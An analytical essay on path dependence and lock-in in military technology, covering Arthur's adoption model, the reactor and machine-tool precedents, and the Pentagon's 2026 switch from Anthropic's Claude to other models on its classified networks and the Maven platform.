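# Path dependence and lock-in in military AI development

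## What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events, and not only on the merits of the options. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how an industry can settle on one technical standard when another would have served as well or better. Some path-dependent processes end in lock-in, a state in which no single actor will take on the expense and disruption of switching, even if another option would be better for all. Both ideas matter for military artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces are choosing suppliers, designs, doctrines and rules for a technology that is still changing fast. Choosing early does little harm if the choices are easy to reverse, but if they become hard to reverse, armed forces may keep using whatever was ready first long after something better exists.

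Railway gauge is the usual example of path dependence. Over half of the world's railway routes use the standard width of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces to a group of coal tramways near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on them and used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for builders elsewhere. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, and many would choose one today if the choice were open, but they do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

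### Lock-in and the things that resemble it

Increasing returns and switching costs both helped hold the gauge in place. Increasing returns mean that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A new line gained most by matching its neighbours, so nearly every new line did. Increasing returns can also come from learning, as makers improve a product by building and repairing many copies of it. Switching costs are everything lost or spent in moving from one option to another, including money, time, retraining, re-approval and lost performance. Spain's variant railway gauge has become more of a nuisance as the country's economy has merged with the rest of Europe's, but Puffert reports that the estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has ruled out conversion.

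Foreclosure is slower and harder to see. It is the loss of an alternative because nobody funds, tests or learns it any longer. Once the engineers who understood a rival design have retired, going back to it means paying for their knowledge a second time. (A local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a very different design would be better, is a separate trap, and a designer can fall into it without any competitors at all.)

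Several more ordinary conditions look like lock-in. Users of a popular product are not locked in if they could switch quickly at little cost and stay because they like it. Sunk cost is money already spent, and it explains why an army keeps an old radar that costs less to run than a new one would cost to buy and run. Puffert regards this as the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Stephenson's railway gauge, by contrast, outlasted the rails and wheels of his day because new track had to fit the wheels still running and new wheels had to fit the track. Inertia can also look like lock-in. An office may keep a clumsy program because nobody has looked at the alternatives, but a single manager who wants a change can replace it.

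### Arthur's adoption model

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its standard mathematical form. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose whichever of two technologies pays more at that moment. His 1989 article added a table of payoffs that economists have argued over ever since. In the table, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A pays 10 to its first adopter, and its payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions of A. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adoptions of B.

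| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

A and B offer equal payoffs at thirty adoptions, and beyond that B's is higher. But B never reaches thirty adoptions. The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, because B still has no users, and the gap is wider for every later buyer. If each buyer keeps the payoff available on the day of purchase, a hundred buyers collect a total of 1,495 from A, when they could have had 1,885 from B. Yet each buyer chose the higher payoff available at the time. By the same calculation, B's total exceeds A's only when more than 61 people buy, so A is the right choice in a small market.

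Oddly, this famous example contains no path dependence. The buyers are identical, so their order makes no difference and an observer who knows the table can predict the result. To bring in chance, Arthur used a version with two kinds of buyer. Call them R and S. In the figures that Puffert adapts from the 1989 article, an R buyer gets 10 from A and 8 from B before anyone has adopted either, an S buyer gets 8 from A and 10 from B, and every payoff rises by 1 with each ten adoptions of that technology. Write a for the number who have taken A and b for the number who have taken B. An S buyer gives up the preferred option when

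8 + a/10 > 10 + b/10,

which is to say when a − b > 20. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, both kinds of buyer choose A, the lead grows with each sale, and B gets no new users. By symmetry, a lead of more than twenty for B shuts out A. The general rule is that the threshold equals the strength of the dissenters' preference (here 2) divided by the gain per adoption (here one tenth). If users learn twice as fast, the lead needed falls to ten.

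Which technology wins depends on the order in which buyers arrive. If R and S buyers are equally common and arrive in random order, A's lead rises or falls by one with each adoption and eventually crosses one of the two thresholds for good. If buyers stick to their own taste when payoffs are equal, this takes an average of 21 squared, or 441, adoptions. An early lead is an advantage held by the first state, firm or design to field something useful. If A begins seven adoptions ahead, its chance of winning rises from one in two to two in three. A lead short of the threshold therefore improves A's odds but does not guarantee that it wins. The counterpart in military competition is a marginal lead, one small enough that a rival could plausibly close it within months. A decisive advantage, at the other extreme, is a lead so large that rivals together could not resist the leader.

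In this second version, neither technology is better for everyone, so the result is path-dependent but not a mistake. Path dependence and error are separate, but many discussions of lock-in treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

All of this depends on increasing returns. Arthur also analysed diminishing returns, where an option gets worse with use, as hydroelectric power does once builders have taken the best dam sites. The less-used technology then becomes the better choice, so buyers move back to it, and each technology ends up with about half the market whatever happened early on. Even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience eventually run out. Writers on AI sometimes overlook these possibilities. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that recent accounts of people gradually losing control to AI include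 feedback that reinforces the trend but leave out feedback that would slow it.

### When lock-in is a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this literature. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorted claims of path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the choice was a good one. A factory may live for decades with the power system its founders installed, and they may have foreseen that perfectly well.
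- Second-degree: the choice looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known it when they made it.
- Third-degree: the choice was wrong, and people had, or could have got, the knowledge and the means to do better. Liebowitz and Margolis (1996), in *Should Technology Choice Be a Concern of Antitrust Policy?*, stress that the error must have been avoidable at the time of the original decision.

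Only the last of these is a failure in any useful sense, they argue, and they think it rare. Their case against Arthur's table starts with foresight. Suppose the payoff depends on how many people finally adopt, and buyers expect well over thirty. Then everyone can see that B is the better bet, everyone knows that the others can see it, and they choose B. If instead each buyer is stuck with the payoff on the day of purchase, the table rewards those who wait, and it is hard to see why anybody goes first. (Arthur had an answer to that one: his buyers' old machines wear out on a date they do not control, and they cannot do without a replacement.)

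The other half of the objection is that a firm owning B can pay early buyers to take it and recover the money from later ones. In the table, the first buyer needs a payment of 6 to be as well off with B as with A, the second needs 5.7, and after twenty buyers B needs no subsidy. The subsidy totals 63, compared with the 390 that a hundred buyers would gain. But even on the critics' own assumptions, the subsidy is cheap only early on. If the firm waits until fifty people have taken A, the next buyer can get 15 from A, and the subsidy needed to start B rises to about 207, with fewer buyers left to recover it from.

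Critics have argued well against particular examples of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typists and employers had kept each other on an inferior keyboard since the 1890s, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor. The history of video recorders also supports the critics. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 with a larger cassette and a longer recording time, and Liebowitz and Margolis report that it was outselling Betamax within months. Betamax lost its head start to a product that buyers liked better. Increasing returns still contributed, since, as Puffert notes, manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, and video rental shops later drove Betamax out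 of the market.

Britain's coal wagons are harder for the critics to dismiss. The wagons were small and badly braked, yet the railways ran them until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Other countries already used larger wagons. But collieries and other firms owned much of the British stock, the law entitled them to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The railways changed their wagons after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines. Whether keeping the old wagons was an avoidable error depends on whether reforming ownership would have been worth the cost, which Scott did not settle.

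Puffert's broader reply is that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so most real cases could not have been avoided, but they still matter. He seems right. The critics are also right that regret alone proves nothing, and their standard gives a practical test for any alleged case of lock-in, which is whether a better alternative was known, feasible and affordable at the time. "Known" should include whatever a reasonable trial would have revealed, since Liebowitz and Margolis count information that somebody could have obtained. "Feasible" means that the alternative would have worked with the engineering, staff and law of the day. "Affordable" means that the gain exceeded the whole switching cost, including the cost of getting everyone to move together.

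Foreclosure makes the test hard to apply, because nobody can show that an alternative was better if nobody developed it. The light-water nuclear reactor, which Cowan (1990) says dominates largely because the US Navy developed it early for submarines, raises this difficulty. A buyer who has yet to choose can still learn from such cases, because testing an alternative costs least before it has lost its funding.

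### What military AI covers

Military AI includes several different kinds of product. Image analysis software, among the most established, finds vehicles, ships and buildings in drone video and satellite pictures. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to do this. Targeting and planning software combines these detections with radar tracks, intercepted signals and maps, and proposes what to strike, with which weapon and in what order. Language models produce text and computer code, and can summarise intelligence reports, answer staff officers' questions and draft plans. Autonomous drones carry smaller programs that can steer without satellite navigation or stay on a target after jamming has cut the radio link. Headquarters software also has two layers. The model layer is the AI model that produces answers, and the platform layer is the software around it that holds the data, workflows and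 user accounts. A ministry may find one layer easy to replace and the other very hard.

General AI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a program that only recognises tanks. Language models come closest to it. A self-directed system chooses its own intermediate steps or targets without a person approving each one. A system can have broad abilities without being self-directed, and vice versa. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, is self-directed if it picks its own target, but it can do almost nothing else. A language model that drafts a campaign plan and stops for an officer's approval at every step has broad abilities but very little self-direction. Agents built on language models, which work through long tasks using other software, can have both.

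### Why a defence ministry is not a market

The argument that harmful lock-in is unlikely depends on someone being able to profit by spotting the better option and moving buyers to it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, concede that this protection weakens where nobody owns the alternatives or where people cannot strike voluntary bargains, and that in such cases "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence". They had law, social institutions and despotic rule in mind, and did not discuss weapons buying. A ministry that signs contracts with private firms is closer to a market than a despot is, so their concession applies to weapons buying only in part, and how far it applies depends on some peculiarities of defence.

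The most obvious difference is that there is one buyer. In Arthur's table a hundred customers decide separately, and a technology that loses the first few can still win the rest. A national defence ministry may choose once for the whole force and not reconsider for years. A losing firm with no other customers then stops learning, and its design comes closer to being foreclosed. This danger varies widely between products. Companies that make language models have large civilian markets to sustain them whatever a ministry decides, whereas a specialist in targeting software may have nowhere else to sell.

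Military programmes also run for a long time. Ships and aircraft serve for decades, and officials write the requirements years before delivery, while a new AI model can overtake its predecessor in months. The interfaces, data formats, training courses and approvals that people built around a model are more likely to last than the model itself. The office that would have to pay for a change is often not the one that would benefit from it, and the savings may arrive under another government. An organisation that is formally a single buyer can therefore still meet the definition of lock-in, because no single part of it will pay for the change. Sydow et al. (2009) similarly apply the theory inside organisations, and describe self-reinforcing mechanisms that lead an organisation into lock-in by stages.

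Secrecy removes some of the foresight the critics rely on. A firm outside the programme may not know what the current system does badly, so it cannot tell whether it has something better to offer, and it needs cleared staff and approved networks before it can try. The ministry is also short of evidence, because a targeting system may go for years without facing a capable enemy, whereas an ordinary company finds out within weeks whether its new accounting software works. Exercises are an imperfect substitute, particularly when the staff who design them have built their methods around the equipment they already own. Defence buyers will therefore struggle to meet the "known" part of the test more often than the other two.

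In some ways, having a single buyer weakens lock-in. The buyer does not have to persuade a hundred others to switch with it, which was the problem with the coal wagons, and Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a large user may profit from switching whatever everyone else does. A single buyer also has more reason to experiment. Each trial of an unproven technology improves it and reveals something about its merits. A private buyer bears the cost of a trial while others share the benefit, but a ministry that buys for the whole force keeps much more of the benefit. David noticed an example in the history of the typewriter. The US Navy tried retraining its typists on the Dvorak keyboard in the 1940s, and he thought ordinary firms had little reason to do the same because a typist could take the new skill to another employer.

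## Two military precedents: power reactors and machine tools

Military buyers sometimes determine which design of a new technology civilians later use. Early on, armed forces may be the only customers willing to pay for the technology, and civilian buyers who arrive later find one design cheaper and better understood than the others. People who make this argument usually cite two American cases from the early Cold War. The US Navy backed one kind of nuclear reactor, and the US Air Force backed one way of automating machine tools. Both designs became dominant, but it is harder to establish how much the military caused this and whether a better design was passed over.

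### The light-water reactor

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat out of the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Its main rivals in the 1950s were gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors. Gas-graphite reactors, which Britain and France favoured, used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry the heat. Canada worked on reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Both rivals could run on natural uranium. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which Western Europe could not yet make in quantity, but the United States already had large enrichment plants for its bombs.

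The Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and graphite cores were too bulky. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose a design that used ordinary ("light") water under high pressure, and USS *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in USS *Seawolf*, but it had problems and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one. Light water was probably the right choice for submarines.

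In 1953 the Eisenhower administration dropped plans for an aircraft carrier reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Rickover's organisation ran the job, and the station began supplying electricity in December 1957. Britain had opened a gas-graphite station at Calder Hall in 1956, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gas-cooled reactors at first "seemed poised to dominate". Calder Hall also made plutonium for British bombs. Military money therefore supported both leading designs, the American and the British, which complicates any claim that it favoured only one.

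The American market opened in December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a light-water station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price that looked competitive with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. The two firms signed about a dozen of these contracts by 1966 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Those losses subsidized the design that already had the early lead, whereas critics of lock-in theory expect subsidies to rescue a better technology. American utilities ordered roughly fifty more reactors in 1966 and 1967, nearly all light-water, before Oyster Creek had produced any power.

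Europe followed more slowly. In 1958 the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear community, agreed on a programme of loans and enriched fuel for American-type reactors. France had reasons to hold out. *Political Designs*, a history of two French reactors, shows how closely their design was tied to national policy after the war. But the French government gave up gas-graphite reactors in 1969, and the national utility built its main fleet with light-water reactors. Britain persisted with gas cooling into the 1980s, and Canada kept to heavy water. As Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, light water was already entrenched by the time other technologies were ready for the market.

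The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that most reactors in use are still pressurised-water reactors, the type Rickover chose, and that they became predominant in the 1970s. Seven of the eight most recent construction starts in the association's *Reactor Database* are light-water designs.

The evidence that a rival design was better is much weaker. Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior", which reports an opinion, not a measurement. Some engineering advantages support that opinion. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter and so turn more of their heat into electricity, and Canada's heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down. But the rivals also had serious failures. Britain ordered the gas-cooled station at Dungeness B in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. Fort St. Vrain, the largest gas-cooled power reactor in the United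 States, closed in 1989 after a decade of breakdowns.

Those failures do not settle the matter either, because engineers had far more practice with light water. The world's reactors, most of them light-water, produced 83.7 percent of their maximum possible output in 2025, but according to the World Nuclear Association the largest improvements came in the 1980s and 1990s, long after the main choices were made. Building times are just as hard to interpret. Zhangzhou 2 in China, a pressurised light-water reactor, took 62 months to build, while Rajasthan 7 in India, a heavy-water reactor, took 163. The association attributes China's speed to building standardised designs in series, and Indian engineers might have done the same with enough orders.

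The loss of the alternatives is best dated to the fixed-price contracts of 1963 to 1966. Until then, an American utility could still have waited for a comparison of reactor designs. The Atomic Energy Commission, funded by Congress, was best placed to provide one, but none of the five experimental designs in its 1954 programme was gas-cooled. Governments in Europe and Canada also had a chance to keep a rival design going, and Canada did so.

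By the standards of Liebowitz and Margolis, the Navy's choice was first-degree path dependence, a lasting decision that made sense. The civilian result is second-degree at most, because nobody in 1963 knew which design would prove cheapest over forty years, and it is still unclear that light water was the wrong one. To call it third-degree, we would need some reason to think that a full-size trial would have revealed a better design in time. The rival designs also did not disappear. Construction of a 600-megawatt gas-cooled reactor began at Xuwei in China in November 2026, although its builders have had far less operating experience to draw on in developing the technology.

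### Numerical control

Machinists traditionally shaped metal by working the handles of a lathe or milling machine. In the late 1940s engineers tried two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape then drove the machine to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool and put the instructions on tape as numbers. The historian David Noble traced how numerical control displaced record-playback.

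General Electric demonstrated record-playback in 1947. According to Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), it reproduced movements to a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as the template-tracing machines then on sale. It did not sell. The equipment had about two hundred electronic tubes, and visitors thought it too complicated for a workshop. General Electric showed it to machine builders rather than to the small firms that might have used it. It was also limited to cuts that a machinist could make by hand, though Noble estimates that these made up more than 90 percent of metalworking.

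The Air Force's new aircraft had wing panels that needed cutting along as many as five axes at once. In 1949 it took up a proposal from John Parsons, a maker of helicopter blades, and in 1952 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, counts at least 62 million dollars of military spending on the method between 1949 and 1959. Before 1953 only one machine builder had invested its own money in it. In 1955 the method's promoters persuaded the Air Force to change the specification for its stockpile of machine tools from template tracing to numerical control, although the only complete numerically controlled machine was still in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the machines in contractors' factories, and paid the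 contractors to learn to use them.

The Air Force also settled the choice of programming language. MIT's system, called APT, could control machines with five axes and let firms exchange programs, which the Air Force valued in case it had to move production in wartime. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but their senior managers imposed APT anyway, partly because the Air Force reimbursed their costs. Smaller firms were not reimbursed, and APT needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble argues that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

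Thomas Edwards, the first officer to monitor the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording movements would usually be cheaper than digital control because it needed no high-speed computer. MIT's machine required 15,000 commands a minute, and Edwards thought digital control better suited to jobs needing a hundred or fewer. He supported a bid by the machine builder Giddings and Lewis to use record-playback on a large milling machine for Lockheed. Giddings and Lewis bought the equipment, the only complete system General Electric ever sold, but switched to a form of numerical control before regular production began.

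Record-playback lost its last good chance with that machine. A former General Electric manager told Noble that the firm had stopped promoting the system after 1949, which is hard to reconcile with its part in the Lockheed bid two years later. Noble had to rely on such memories because vital Air Force records had been destroyed. General Electric could have kept the method in use for longer by taking it to small workshops. The Air Force could have done so by paying for a separate recording machine that Edwards had proposed, which would have left production machines free while tapes were made.

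Noble himself puts more emphasis on managers than on the military. He thinks managers disliked record-playback because it left machinists in charge of the pace of work at a time of bitter strikes. A British study in 1968 gives him some support. It found six record-playback machines in use, and their operators had kept both their pay and their control of the process. But if managers were the main obstacle, the Air Force mattered less to the outcome, because managers had already seen the system and declined it in 1947, two years before the Air Force funded an alternative.

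The Society for the History of Technology described the book's reception as "distinctly polarized". In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner objected that small workshops had taken up numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that experienced machinists still ran it. Kuttner ran a company in the field, so he had an interest in the matter, and he was writing on holiday without the book to hand. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, called it a "mixture of the masterful and the overstated" and doubted that small firms owned most of the machines. He cited a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of all machine tools and 60 percent of the numerically controlled ones. But the figures support Kuttner's case more than Fallows allowed. By 1983, smaller plants had the same share of numerically controlled machines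 as of machine tools in general, so the early barriers had not kept them out for good.

Later economic research does not support the stronger claim. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that industries more exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their output per worker and cut production jobs, while union members were shielded from the losses. This suggests that the winning technology was productive, but it does not show whether record-playback would have done better, because no industry adopted it on a comparable scale.

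For complex aircraft parts, numerical control is a first-degree case, since its rival could not do the work. For simpler parts, the case for third-degree path dependence is stronger than it is for reactors, because record-playback was a known alternative and had worked in a demonstration. But nobody used it in ordinary production for long enough to learn how its costs compared. APT is a stronger candidate, since companies gave up languages they knew to be adequate, partly because someone else was paying. But the Air Force got the interchangeability it wanted, so if adopting APT was an error, it hurt firms outside the programme.

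The choice also did not lock in foreign manufacturers. Albert Thomas, an independent American inventor, had designed a cheaper control system around motors accurate enough to need no automatic correction, but could not sell it. By 1972, according to a trade journal that Noble cites, 90 percent of Japanese machines used this simpler approach, while American firms still followed the tradition that MIT and the Air Force had begun. In 1986 the US government negotiated limits on machine tool imports from Japan and other countries. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) attributes these limits mainly to national security concerns. Record-playback survived in robotics, where it was the usual method for decades.

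### Integrated circuits

Military orders had a different effect on the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby built an early one at Texas Instruments in 1958. As Kreps (2026) recounts in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, Kilby's official task, funded by the Army, was to shrink electronics by stacking ceramic wafers, an approach he thought was a dead end. The new circuits were too expensive for civilian products, but the Air Force cared more about reliability than price, because every soldered joint in a missile could fail. With Air Force money, Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits.

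General Bernard Schriever, introducing Air Force Systems Command's own account of the work, acknowledged "considerable financial and technical risk" and recalled that some people had criticised the Air Force's solution. In autumn 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits to guide the Minuteman II missile. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, the Minuteman programme had overtaken NASA's Apollo moon programme as the largest consumer of integrated circuits. FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*, a popular online history, estimates that the federal government bought nearly all American output of integrated circuits in 1962, 72 percent in 1965 and 42 percent in 1972. The exact shares are uncertain, but the government's share clearly fell. Makers of calculators and computers became the larger customers, and Intel developed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator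 company.

The armed forces and NASA were almost the only early customers for integrated circuits, but the armed forces did not dictate the industry's later course. This is probably because missile builders and calculator makers wanted much the same things: small size, reliability and, once volumes rose, a low price. In machine tools, by contrast, few civilian workshops needed to cut metal along five axes. Early military buying seems most likely to close off alternatives when the military's requirements are unusual and suppliers have little reason to serve anyone else.

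### From machines to software

Light water reactors were hard to displace partly because of the concrete and steel already in place, but also because trained engineers, fuel supplies and a long record of repairs favoured them. Software has equivalents of the last three, even though an office can sometimes replace a program in a day. The reactors that closed in 2025, by comparison, had an average age of 48.7 years, according to the World Nuclear Association. APT was itself software and easy to copy, but contractors could not easily avoid it because they needed it to win Air Force work.

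Ada, another military programming language, had nearly the opposite fate. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's weapons used some 400 languages and variants, and officials promoted Ada, then new, to replace them. Ding and Dafoe describe how the armed services resisted while commercial software advanced much faster. One Pentagon executive conceded that adopting any existing language would have done more for cost and quality. Ada left the armed forces further from the civilian practice they could have borrowed, but it did not lock in the technology for everyone.

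The size of the civilian market probably explains the difference. Aircraft companies working for the Air Force were the main early customers for numerical control, but by the 1980s the Pentagon was one software customer among many. Advanced AI models look more like the second case, since private firms developed them and the government is, as Kreps puts it, a customer "rather than sponsor". A ministry's choice of language model is therefore unlikely to decide what civilians use, but it could leave the ministry with standards that the rest of the industry has abandoned. APT is the closer precedent for targeting software and armed drones, where the armed forces are the main buyers and can require every supplier to use the same data formats.

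These two cases don't show how likely lock-in is. Scholars studied them because something seemed to have gone wrong, and nobody has counted the military standards that civilian buyers ignored or that better products soon replaced.

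## The cost of switching: Claude and Maven in the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense began removing Anthropic's Claude, then the only advanced AI model running on its classified networks, because of a contract dispute rather than poor performance. Over the same months, the department planned to spend more on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform in which military staff had been using Claude. Organisations are rarely ordered to replace one layer of their software while they expand the other, so these events allow a comparison of switching costs at the model layer and the platform layer.

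### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had an early but narrow lead in the Pentagon. In July 2025 the department signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025), each worth up to 200 million dollars (DefenseScoop, 2026). Seven months later Claude was still the only model on classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Anthropic's lead therefore lay mainly in security approvals and in the work staff had already built around its model.

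Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract covering "all lawful purposes". It said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). In Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official objected that the limits of both categories were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate each use separately or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. Beyond that, he said in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), people had to place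 some trust in the armed forces to behave properly. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Much of the dispute was about who should have the final say, because a supplier's contract terms can restrict a military much as a regulation does.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies,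 Contractors* (2026). Air Force Times dates the formal designation to 3 March. The Pentagon's public statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), came two days later.

Anthropic sued over the designation, which Hegseth had issued under two laws, and the courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.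 Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its work to other models.

### Replacing the model

Many users did not want to switch from Claude. Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The military went on using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the blacklisting. Some staff put off replacing it because they were still using it to build workflows (series of automated tasks). Developers stood to lose agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data. Elsewhere, people went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

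Some of this delay came from doubts that the order would last, rather than from switching costs. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly because he or she expected the government and Anthropic to settle before the six months were up. If an office rebuilt its workflows for ChatGPT and the Pentagon then readmitted Anthropic, the office would have paid for a move it did not need, and perhaps for another one back. That risk gave even offices with modest switching costs a reason to wait if they thought the order might be reversed.

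Officials and contractors gave very different estimates of how long the change would take.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate or claim |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months to hand over to another provider |
| 17 March | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | More than a month before the transition could begin |
| Spring | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one |
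| 10 September | Michael | About 90 percent moved, with the rest due by the end of the month |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | Replacement complete |

Stanley was speaking of the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives Michael's estimate. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a television interview in which Sankar said the replacement was complete and had caused no operational impact. If Sankar is right, the switch took at most seven and a half months, longer than Hegseth allowed but far less than Saunders expected.

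One reason for the difference is that Saunders was describing the certification of a new system, whereas on Maven the platform stayed in place and only the model changed. Replacements were also readily available because Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon contracts. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reports that testing started at the beginning of March, three days after Hegseth's declaration, when the department began asking 25 "power users" which rival models they favoured. On 1 May the department announced agreements to put other companies' products on classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies, while DefenseScoop counted eight. Staff also had little choice, and one official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over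 this".

The official figures should be treated with some caution. Michael gave a rough estimate without saying what it measured, and 90 percent of systems could be very different from 90 percent of the work. The last tenth may well have been the hardest. He also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Yet in late May The Star was still describing a race to find alternatives, so either Maven was well ahead of the rest of the department or it changed models fairly quickly in early summer. Sankar's claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with the spring reports of lost agents and searches in Excel, unless "operational" covers only combat and its planning. Neither man was an independent source, since Michael was defending the department's decision and Sankar was defending a product.

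Of the switching costs, re-approval is the easiest to put dates on. Before software can run on a military network, officials have to review its security and authorise it for that network, and permission for one network does not automatically extend to another. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months. The department's general-purpose AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as its first model. Officials had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude, as DefenseScoop reported. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI expected to join in "early July". ChatGPT went live on 31 August, after months of security testing,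 according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The launch came nearly two months later than OpenAI had expected, even though the department wanted the product and it was for unclassified work.

Retraining users is much harder to measure. Every model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American points out, and people who have used one for months learn which of its answers to check. With a new model they have to learn this again. This leads to small errors and extra checking, which a count of systems moved would not include.

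As for performance, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But those newer versions had months of further development behind them, so the comparison does not show what users gave up in March. One official told Vincent nearly the opposite, that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. That is a twelvefold difference, but the official put it down to what GenAI.mil lacked: it did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. Most of the gap may therefore come from the software around the model. (The department was already teaching sailors to build agents in July, so access probably varied from office to office.)

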